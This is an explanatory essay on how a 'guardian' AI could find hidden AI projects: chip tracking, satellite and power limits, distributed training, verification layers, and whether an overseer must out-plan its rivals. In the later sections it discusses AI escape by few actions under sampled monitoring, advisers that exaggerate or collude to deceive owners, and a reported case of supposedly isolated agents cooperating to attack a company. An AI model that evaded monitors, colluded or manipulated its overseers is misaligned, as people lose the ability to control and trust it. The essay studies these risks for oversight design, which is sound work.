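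Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But a system that responded automatically to the satellite warning would have started a nuclear war. His first reason for doubt required him to think about what an attacker would want, which a guardian that plans poorly might not do. The missing radar confirmation would have been enough reason to doubt the warning. A fixed rule can require confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

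American strategists had considered the same danger in 1960. Air Force Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argued for nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to launch them at the first ambiguous warning. A passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria describes warning time and survivability as partial substitutes, since a force that can survive an attack needs less early warning.

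A guardian's designers could also gain time by making the automatic response reversible. An alarm might cut a site's power for two days while inspectors visited, and any permanent penalty would still require a human decision. Innocent owners would lose two days' work, for which the guardian's owners could compensate them. The pause would work against a slow project only if the inspectors could reach a conclusion before the power came back on. If about 1,000 innocent sites out of 10 million set off alarms, inspectors would need to visit all of them in those two days. A rival could make this harder by setting off alarms at other people's sites until the inspectors fell behind or the public demanded an end to the pauses.

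## Estimates of how well hidden AI projects could be found

Several groups have estimated how visible a hidden AI project would be, mostly to learn whether governments could verify a treaty that limits AI development. They assume that human inspectors and intelligence agencies would do the searching, but a guardian AI with the same cameras, power meters and records would face the same physical limits.

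Most of the estimates concern AI chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### Known sites, new chips and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the overseer's job into keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, keeping newly made chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding the unmonitored sites that already exist.

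They think an overseer could manage the first two with known methods. It can monitor a known site with inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and shut it down if doubts remain. New chips come from very few places. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An overseer could track every chip from the factory onwards and, as a last resort, halt production. Tracking needs good records and fixed rules, which suit a guardian that plans poorly.

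Hidden sites are harder to monitor because the overseer must first find them. A smaller site leaves fewer traces and is easier to mistake for an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous projects come to need less computing power. But if the overseer controls the supply of new chips, it has to search only for chips that were already in circulation when the treaty began.

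The analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It also covers only specialised AI chips, so it does not establish whether ordinary graphics cards could support a violation.

### What chip records and satellites reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI:

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.2 million | 100% |
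| Traced to an owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Located in catalogued facilities | About 3 million | 15% |

Epoch AI catalogued only big facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so the gap between 78% and 15% does not mean that most chips are hidden. An overseer with legal powers could ask the known owners where their chips are and send someone to count them.

The 4.5 million chips without a named owner are more worrying. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Many of the missing chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked. A detection-specialised guardian should be good at identifying these owners by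 matching sales, customs and company records, but its skill can't make up for sales that nobody recorded.

According to a discussion of its *additional research for plan a*, AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, started a year before a treaty began, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate does not account for the chance that the chips would be found later. The team reports that its members had different intuitions and that it remains very uncertain.

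Satellites can find large sites without any records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Cooling equipment probably explains the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size, while the equipment for 1,000 looks like what hospitals and hotels use.

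Electricity records become less useful at about the same point:

| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Inspectors could visit every data centre in the top row. For the bottom row, the overseer would also have to consider ordinary businesses with similar electricity use, and the United States alone has millions of those. Even a first-rate strategist could not tell what was inside such a building from its roof and electricity bill alone, so the problem is a lack of sensors rather than poor planning.

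The 10 MW limit is uncertain. It is based on only four missed sites in a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more. But the limit holds only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

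Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a rival is less likely to put a data centre on the seabed than on land, and that an overseer would be most likely to notice an underwater one during construction and maintenance.

### How efficiency gains shrink a project

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that this efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years (100,000 ÷ 3²). If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would need about 2,800 (100,000 ÷ 6²).

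| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67,000 | 44,000 | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 | 1.3 years |

At the threefold rate, a project that satellites could probably find today would reach the limit of what they can reliably detect in about two years. The same missing chips would also support more projects, because each would need fewer. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for ten projects of 100,000 chips each, about 90 of 11,000, or about 360 of 2,800.

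The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The sixfold rate in the table is just above this range, but Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could accelerate if AI systems took over AI research.

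*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the slowest rate. It assumes that a strict treaty would cut software gains to 50% a year, but nobody has observed the effect of such a treaty. If the assumption is right, restricting research would give an overseer more than three extra years before the project in the example shrank to 10,000 chips.

Chips also do more work per watt each year, by a factor of about 1.6 according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a 10 MW site filled with new chips in two years could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A rival cut off from new chips would not benefit, so controlling the chip supply limits the number of hidden sites and keeps them easier to detect.

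The starting figure of 100,000 is only an example, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous project needs. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare strictly limit the number of calculations in one training run, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in about a month, and 100,000 would reach the higher one in almost ten months. Satellites could easily miss the smaller project, so enforcing the lower limit would depend on chip tracking and human sources from the start.

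However, efficiency gains help everyone, so whoever has the most chips will probably still have the most capable AI. If a hidden project is dangerous only when it overtakes the monitored ones, a small project may matter less. Scher and Thiergart note that an overseer could then concentrate on the largest chip users. A guardian could not rely on this approach if projects became dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a new weapon.

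### Training spread over many sites

The estimates so far assume that a project occupies one building. In the past, chips that trained a model together had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them close together. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work mostly on their own and combine their results occasionally.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of volunteers contributes the computers. They expect both methods to make training harder to detect and shut down, but argue that export controls on chips would still help.

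Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each site would draw about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. If efficiency tripled each year, the same project would need only about 560 chips per site after two years. Spreading the chips out does not change the total, so it does not affect an overseer that counts chips. This is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. They also note that AI accounted for less than 20% of data centres' power use, so a search for data centres would mostly find sites without AI chips.

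Rahman simulated training on networks of small sites and concluded that such networks could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training, even if each site was too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. He added that an overseer that found one site might be unable to prove the site belonged to a network.

Rahman's simulation goes far beyond any published training run of this kind, the largest of which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. He took the main efficiency figures from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies training in parallel, then extrapolated them by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. He considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain at the largest scales.

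Experts disagree about how well hidden AI projects could be found. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the strongest sceptical position as the view that training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also quotes earlier work that found it unclear whether detection methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, is more hopeful. Its proposed treaty originally required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on the chips' memory, which MIRI calculates would nearly double the cost of an unregistered network and require five times as many sites. MIRI thinks this limit, together with chip tracking, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, makes it "highly unlikely"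 that such an operation could stay secret.

Rahman agrees that these measures work best in combination, and that limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic would probably fail. He also notes that the overseer benefits from a tradeoff, because a faster project needs more sites and a slower one gives people more time to report it. An overseer with a 3% chance of discovering a network each month would have a 17% chance over six months and a 52% chance over two years.

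Planning better would not make it easier for an overseer to spot a single small site from above. But the sites in a network may share an owner, a supplier or a maintenance crew, so an overseer could pool the evidence about them, as with the twenty institutes. Spreading training over many sites therefore turns part of the sensing problem into one of connecting evidence, which is mostly pattern recognition.

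### Six layers of verification

No single method covers all of these gaps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The most complete record of what chips do | Severe security problems; some chips might need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
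| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | May need no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

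Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. They found plausible solutions to every technical obstacle they identified, but expect that a state could evade the three hardware layers until much more research is complete. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it might miss smaller ones.

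A device attached to a chip cannot report on a chip that nobody has found, so the overseer would rely mainly on the three layers that involve people to find hidden sites. These layers may be less independent than they look, because whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, and a group loyal enough to defeat one might also defeat the other. Suppose each layer has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site. If all three were independent, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. If whistleblower programmes and interviews always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 64%.

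Other researchers are more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, partly because they address a different part of the problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Its scheme would put special hardware in those data centres and create a jointly trusted data centre to run checks. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible with enough political will, since inspectors with physical access can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. This is good evidence that overseers could monitor known sites, but much weaker evidence that they could find unknown ones.

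### Finding projects through people

An overseer can also start with the people who would carry out a forbidden project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies first identify people and organisations likely to do restricted research, much as they have searched for secret weapons programmes. Financial records might then show chip rentals or hiring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's treaty proposal, notes that a data centre also needs equipment suppliers and ventilation technicians, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site in an interview.

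A detection-specialised guardian could do much of this. It could notice that several specialists had left their jobs in the same month and that a company with no obvious need for chips had begun renting them. Both proposals also recommend sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruits, customers or suppliers. Inventing a story that a suspicious target will believe, and adjusting it when the target asks questions, requires a model of the target's mind, so people would probably have to do this for a guardian that lacked one.

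Hopes for whistleblowers may be too high. MIRI argues that a large network would need so many technicians that nobody could guarantee their silence, but Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff and went about 15 years without an important defector. MIRI's treaty proposal reasonably replies that governments would probably adopt such a treaty only if people were widely afraid of AI, and that frightened people have a stronger motive to report a secret project. The treaty would also protect and reward whistleblowers. Even so, efficiency gains weaken this method too, because smaller sites employ fewer people.

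Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification methods designed today would still work once AI becomes much more capable. Developers could update some of them quickly, but replacing hardware takes years. A superintelligent system might even find a new way to make advanced chips, which an overseer that tracked only the existing factories would miss. More sensors at those factories would not help, because somebody would have to realise that the list of things to monitor was out of date. In one future that Scher and Thiergart imagine, a superhuman AI runs the monitoring and replaces their ideas with better ones. A guardian deliberately kept weak at planning might be unable to do this.

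## Arguments over whether the guardian must plan as well as its rivals

A guardian that specialises in detection has little of the foresight needed to notice that it is tracking the wrong things. Writers on AI disagree about how much this matters. Some think an overseer must be a good strategist to stop a rival that is one, some think a weaker planner can manage with good evidence and fixed rules, and others would let the overseer rely on advisers for strategy. Most of these writers are considering developers who oversee an AI system they built themselves, which they can pause and inspect. A guardian may not even know where its rival is, so these writers' reassuring arguments may not fully apply to it.

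### Only a strategist can stop a strategist

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found it "worryingly plausible", but not obvious, that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining the power to take over the world. An agent in this sense makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. If only such agents can stop each other, the ones standing guard create a new danger, because they could take over the world themselves if they cooperated.

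The case for the hypothesis rests on plans that are beyond human ability. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes plans that people could not have invented from plans that people could not recognise as harmful while they were under way. The distinction determines what an overseer can do:

| | Overseer can recognise the plan in time | Overseer cannot recognise it in time |
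|---|---|---|
| Overseer could have invented it | Block it in advance or stop it partway | Block it in advance, if there are few such plans |
| Overseer could not have invented it | Stop it partway | Neither, without more capable help |

A guardian with superhuman pattern recognition would move some plans from the right-hand column to the left, but would do little to move any from the bottom row to the top.

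Matching the rival's planning ability might not be enough either. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The thief needs only one method that works. The guard could have thought of any particular method, but he cannot block them all, because there are so many and most look innocent until it is too late.

Carlsmith's essay also weakens the original hypothesis. He still expects that reliably closing off a superintelligence's harmful options would require superhuman help, but not necessarily from the same kind of superintelligent agent. Several weaker, narrower or less agent-like systems might provide it together, perhaps with people. A detection-specialised guardian could be one of those systems, but a person or another system would still have to anticipate the plans it could not recognise.

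Neyman is confident for a simpler reason. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, he imagines the night watchman telling Russia that it can see preparations to invade Poland and that the invasion will fail because the night watchman is far more powerful. He thinks Russia would then rationally back down. This argument depends on the night watchman being by far the most capable AI, which a guardian with limited planning would not be. Such a guardian could honestly give the same warning if its owners had overwhelming force, but it would still have to recognise the invasion.

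Taken literally, the claim that only a strategist can stop a strategist is false. The customs officer with fixed odds holds a brilliant smuggler to the same average result as a dull one. In Go, amateurs could beat the program that beat KataGo, so players can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. Supporters of the claim can reply that these games have fixed rules, and that a good strategist looks for moves outside the rules. This reply is convincing for new ways of building dangerous AI, but much weaker for known sites and methods, where the guardian's designers can do the strategic thinking beforehand.

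### Why checking can be easier than devising

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute. Carlsmith sees a similar advantage for overseers, who need only recognise harmful behaviour while it is happening, which is much easier than finding and closing every harmful option in advance.

The size of this advantage depends on what the overseer has to check. In the introduction to the same series of essays, Carlsmith is most optimistic about AI systems doing safety research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. A guardian can test a power meter's accuracy by experiment, but it has no comparable test for whether a supposed weather-forecasting centre is innocent. To recognise a disguised project, it may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind the disguise, which could be almost as hard as inventing it.

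### What interactive proofs guarantee

Computer scientists have proved that a weak checker can verify some claims made by a much stronger opponent. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has very little but can ask questions and choose numbers at random. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on a method by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that such a verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. This includes claims about who wins certain board games with perfect play, so the verifier can become almost certain that one side has a winning strategy without being able to find it.

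For example, the prover might claim that the sum of 2x + 3y + xy over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 is 12, when the true total is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added together. The true formula is 5x + 3. The prover cannot send it, because its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11. It sends 6x + 3 instead, which gives 12.
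2. The verifier picks a random value for x between 0 and 100, say 7. The prover's formula gives 45, while the true one gives 38. The prover now has to defend 45.
3. The verifier sets x to 7 and asks for a formula in y. The true formula is 10y + 14. To make the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 45, the prover sends 17y + 14.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5. The prover's formula gives 99. The verifier puts x = 7 and y = 5 into the original formula, gets 64, and knows that the prover lied.

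A false formula and the true one are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so each random choice has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where they agree. Over both rounds, the prover's chance of getting away with a lie is about 2% at most. With 40 variables instead of two, the total would have about a trillion terms, but the verifier would need only 40 rounds and one calculation with the original formula. If the verifier picked each number from a million possibilities, a lying prover's chance of success would be at most 1 in 25,000. Greater intelligence would not help the prover, because it has to send each formula before it knows the next random number.

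The verifier needs a formally stated claim because, in the last step, the verifier itself has to put numbers into the original formula. Nobody can write such a formula for "this laboratory is not building a dangerous AI".

A guardian could still use such proofs for narrower claims. It could require the owner of a data centre to prove that a log of calculations follows from a declared program and stays within a treaty's limit. The proof would not cover chips that the owner had left out of the log, so the guardian would also need sensors and inspectors to count the chips.

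### Hiding every trace

A violator has to hide every revealing trace, because an overseer needs to find only one. Suppose a project leaves 50 traces and the guardian has an independent 5% chance of recognising each one. The chance that it recognises at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

A rival that plans well can take fewer steps that leave traces. If it needs only 10, the guardian's chance of catching it falls to 40%. The rival can also prepare one cover story that explains all 50 traces. The chances of detection are then no longer independent, and a guardian that believes the story may dismiss everything. The guardian's designers can respond by having it collect evidence that no single story would cover, such as electricity use, staff movements and payments.

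The number of steps also matters when an overseer can check only a sample of actions. Carlsmith describes an AI that can escape by taking five bad actions while its overseers check one action in a thousand. They would miss all five 99.5% of the time. If the escape took a thousand bad actions, they would miss all of them only 37% of the time. Carlsmith adds that overseers can notice a bad action too late to respond. A guardian that plans poorly is therefore safest against projects that are long and slow enough to give it many chances to catch them, provided it can tell the bad actions it checks from innocent ones.

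### Physical limits on clever plans

Even a clever plan may need chips, electricity and buildings. Neyman mentions that in 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, was considering an idea very similar to the night watchman. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already proposed security services that would monitor physical capabilities. They would gather enough information to establish a reliable upper limit on what each untrusted party could do, and act before anyone could do too much. A guardian that used this approach would check whether a rival had enough equipment to be dangerous, and would not need to know what the rival intended.

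Drexler also points out that a superintelligent AI does not necessarily have a decisive advantage. An AI that can break into any computer today may achieve little once equally capable systems have secured those computers. Preparation can therefore reduce what a later rival gains from being clever.

Many innocent organisations own enough equipment to be dangerous, though, so a guardian that watches capabilities would have to inspect them all or limit what they could own. The approach also stops working if a rival finds a way to manage without the equipment, and efficiency gains make that more likely every year. Drexler would build in wide safety margins, which delay the problem but don't show the guardian when the margin has run out.

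His proposal only partly supports a shallow guardian. He wants the security services to have very large advantages in strategic analysis and tactical planning as well as in surveillance. But he thinks society can have superhuman planning without giving it to a single agent with its own goals.

### Borrowing depth from AI advisers

In Drexler's scheme, separate AI systems perform separate tasks. One might propose plans, another look for flaws in them, and a third estimate their costs. People then choose among the options. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of two years of articles, restates the idea that people can steer superintelligent abilities through structured workflows without autonomous agents. A guardian could consult such systems about what a clever rival might try next, while its own planning remained limited.

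An adviser might manipulate the people it advises, and Drexler's answer to this depends on how developers score its advice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if officials adopt it. They would adopt an honest description of the plan 40% of the time and an exaggerated one 90% of the time. The average scores would be:

| What the developers score | Honest advice | Exaggerated advice |
|---|---|---|
| The actual result | 4 | 9 |
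| The result if officials adopt the plan | 10 | 10 |

An adviser trained on the actual result learns to exaggerate, but it has no reason to if it is trained on the result its plan would have if officials adopted it. Drexler concedes that competition between companies that sell advisers could undo this, because customers may prefer the most appealing advice to the best. A guardian's owners could avoid that pressure by not choosing advisers on popularity, but they would still need a way to score plans that nobody had carried out.

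Drexler thinks people can be consulted without making the response too slow, because strategies change slowly and can include rapid responses that people have approved in advance, as American nuclear strategy does. He expects surprises that demand a completely new strategy within moments to be rare. That seems reasonable for a project that takes months to build a data centre, but it is less reassuring if AI systems are doing the forbidden work themselves and can change their approach within hours.

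*AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply to one of Drexler's later articles, doubts that advisers can remain mere tools. It argues that developers can confidently control a sufficiently narrow AI, but the more general an AI becomes, the more they have to treat it as an agent. An adviser that anticipates any plan a rival might make would be far from narrow, because it would need to know about technology, business, politics and people. Drexler replies that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. His example is machine translation, which benefits from knowledge of almost everything but only translates. Planning against an opponent may be harder to confine, since a good plan can involve almost any kind of action.

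### Whether the advisers could collude

Several advisers could check one another, unless they cooperated to deceive their owners. Drexler argues that owners can readily prevent this by using many different systems, giving them different information and opposing roles, and letting none of them remember earlier tasks. Any one critic could then expose the deception, so it would succeed only if all of them took part.

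Carlsmith is much less confident. People who need superhuman help to recognise a superintelligence's plans may also fail to recognise how it colludes with the helpers. He calls relying on untrusted AI systems for this help "extremely dicey". He thinks owners can make collusion harder, for example by giving the helpers deliberately bad examples to check and confirming that they object. But he would much rather use systems that the owners have good reason to trust, and have those help build and check slightly stronger ones.

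OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and joined in attacking Hugging Face, which shows that AI systems can cooperate when nobody intended them to. The incident suggests that owners should test whether their advisers are isolated instead of assuming it from the design. It does not refute Drexler's proposal, which relies on diverse systems with opposing roles.

### Human strategists and teams of weaker systems

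People could also supply the planning depth that the guardian lacks. They already do this in intelligence agencies, and they would probably do most of the planning in Turchin's version of the AI police. According to Carlsmith, this would be enough to deal with superhuman strategies if people could at least recognise every harmful plan an AI could make, although overseers may still be too few or too slow.

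Human strategists should therefore be able to keep up with rival governments and companies that rely on human planning. They may fail even against an AI that is only about as capable as people overall, because its abilities are likely to be uneven. If it were superhuman in one area, it might find a plan there that no human strategist would recognise.

Owners might hope to make up for a guardian's weaker planning by using more planners. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem* discusses an analogy with lifting, in which enough four-year-olds can lift any weight that one five-year-old can. The reader points out that this does not prove that four-year-olds can match any number of five-year-olds. A guardian's team of weaker planners might likewise match one stronger rival but lose to a group of them. The analogy also makes teamwork look too easy, because strength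 adds up in a way that insight may not. For example, a thousand people who can each see two moves ahead cannot necessarily see three moves ahead together.

### Attacking the guardian's own plans

A red team attacks a system on its owners' behalf to find weaknesses, which gives the guardian the benefit of an opponent's planning before a real opponent appears. To do this safely, Carlsmith suggests that the team test each step of a plan separately, so that no single success lets it carry out the whole plan.

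A red team that finds nothing gives only limited reassurance. The team needs to be about as capable as the rival, and even then it may miss something. Carlsmith compares this to two equally clever prisoners, one of whom fails to escape while the other thinks of a way. If the team attacks a replica of the system, the replica may lack the feature that a rival would exploit.

Drexler would deliberately make the attackers' methods in his simulated contests more effective than anyone expects them to be in reality. The defenders would have much greater resources and would have to hold out by a wide margin. This protects against underestimating the methods in the simulation, but not against methods that nobody included.

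The Go experiments support the use of red teams, since researchers found KataGo's weakness only when they trained a program to attack it. New adversaries kept beating the repaired versions, so a guardian's owners would have to keep red-teaming it for as long as it was in service.

### Dividing the guardian's powers

Neyman suggests several ways to divide the work. One system could protect against biological threats, another could stop people from deploying unsafe AI, and a third could negotiate between countries. Alternatively, an American and a Chinese night watchman could oversee each other. The Chinese one might watch the United States and its allies, while the American one watches everyone else.

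Dividing a guardian's powers among several systems makes it harder for any one of them to seize control, and a specialist may need less general planning ability. But division alone does little to help them plan further ahead. Two guardians that plan poorly and have the same sensors and similar training would probably miss the same disguised project. A rival could also benefit from any dispute between them, as Iraq benefited from divisions in the UN Security Council. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the American night watchman tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to stop the American one from intervening.

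Designers could settle some disputes in advance. For example, they could let either guardian pause a suspicious AI project for a few days, but require both to agree before closing it permanently. A rival would then have to deceive both guardians to avoid the pause, but only one to avoid permanent closure.

### The designer's dilemma

Limiting a guardian's planning makes it less able to stop rivals but also less able to become a danger itself. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists three prerequisites for an AI to pose a serious danger by seeking power. It must be able to act and plan strategically, its goals must extend over a long time, and seeking power must be its best way to achieve them. A strict limit on planning removes the first prerequisite. If the designers restore this ability so that the guardian can anticipate its rivals' actions, it may also be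 able to anticipate those of its owners.

Having an adviser plan for the guardian moves the danger of a deep strategist but may not remove it. Suppose the adviser writes the plans, officials approve them, and the guardian carries them out. The officials provide a real check if they study each plan and often refuse. If they approve everything, the adviser and the guardian together form the deep strategist that the designers chose not to build. Automation bias makes officials more likely to approve everything when past advice has been good.

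Some invented numbers show how designers might weigh the two risks. Suppose each extra level of depth halves the risk of catastrophe from rivals and doubles the risk from the guardian:

| Extra levels of depth | Risk from rivals | Risk from the guardian | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 8% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 16% | 17% |

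The best choice here is two extra levels. If better alignment made the guardian four times safer at every level, the best choice would be three, with a total risk of 4.5%.

The disagreement over planning is largely about the column for risk from rivals. Somebody who thinks a guardian must plan as well as its rivals to stop them would expect that risk to stay near 20% until the guardian planned as deeply as they did. If that took four levels, the first three would add danger without reducing the risk from rivals. The total would rise to 28% before falling to 17%, so stopping partway would be the worst choice. Somebody who trusts checking and physical limits might put the risk from rivals at 1% from the start, and then any extra depth would raise the total risk.

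How deeply a guardian should plan may also change over time. Carlsmith thinks that restricting what AI systems can do is most promising for fairly early, weaker systems, and that developers will need a mature science of shaping AI motives by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. On that view, a guardian with limited planning is a temporary measure that could hold off human rivals and modest AI systems while researchers learned how to check the goals of one that plans more deeply. Its owners would have to replace it before rivals became too capable for it to handle, and they could not rely on it to warn them in time.
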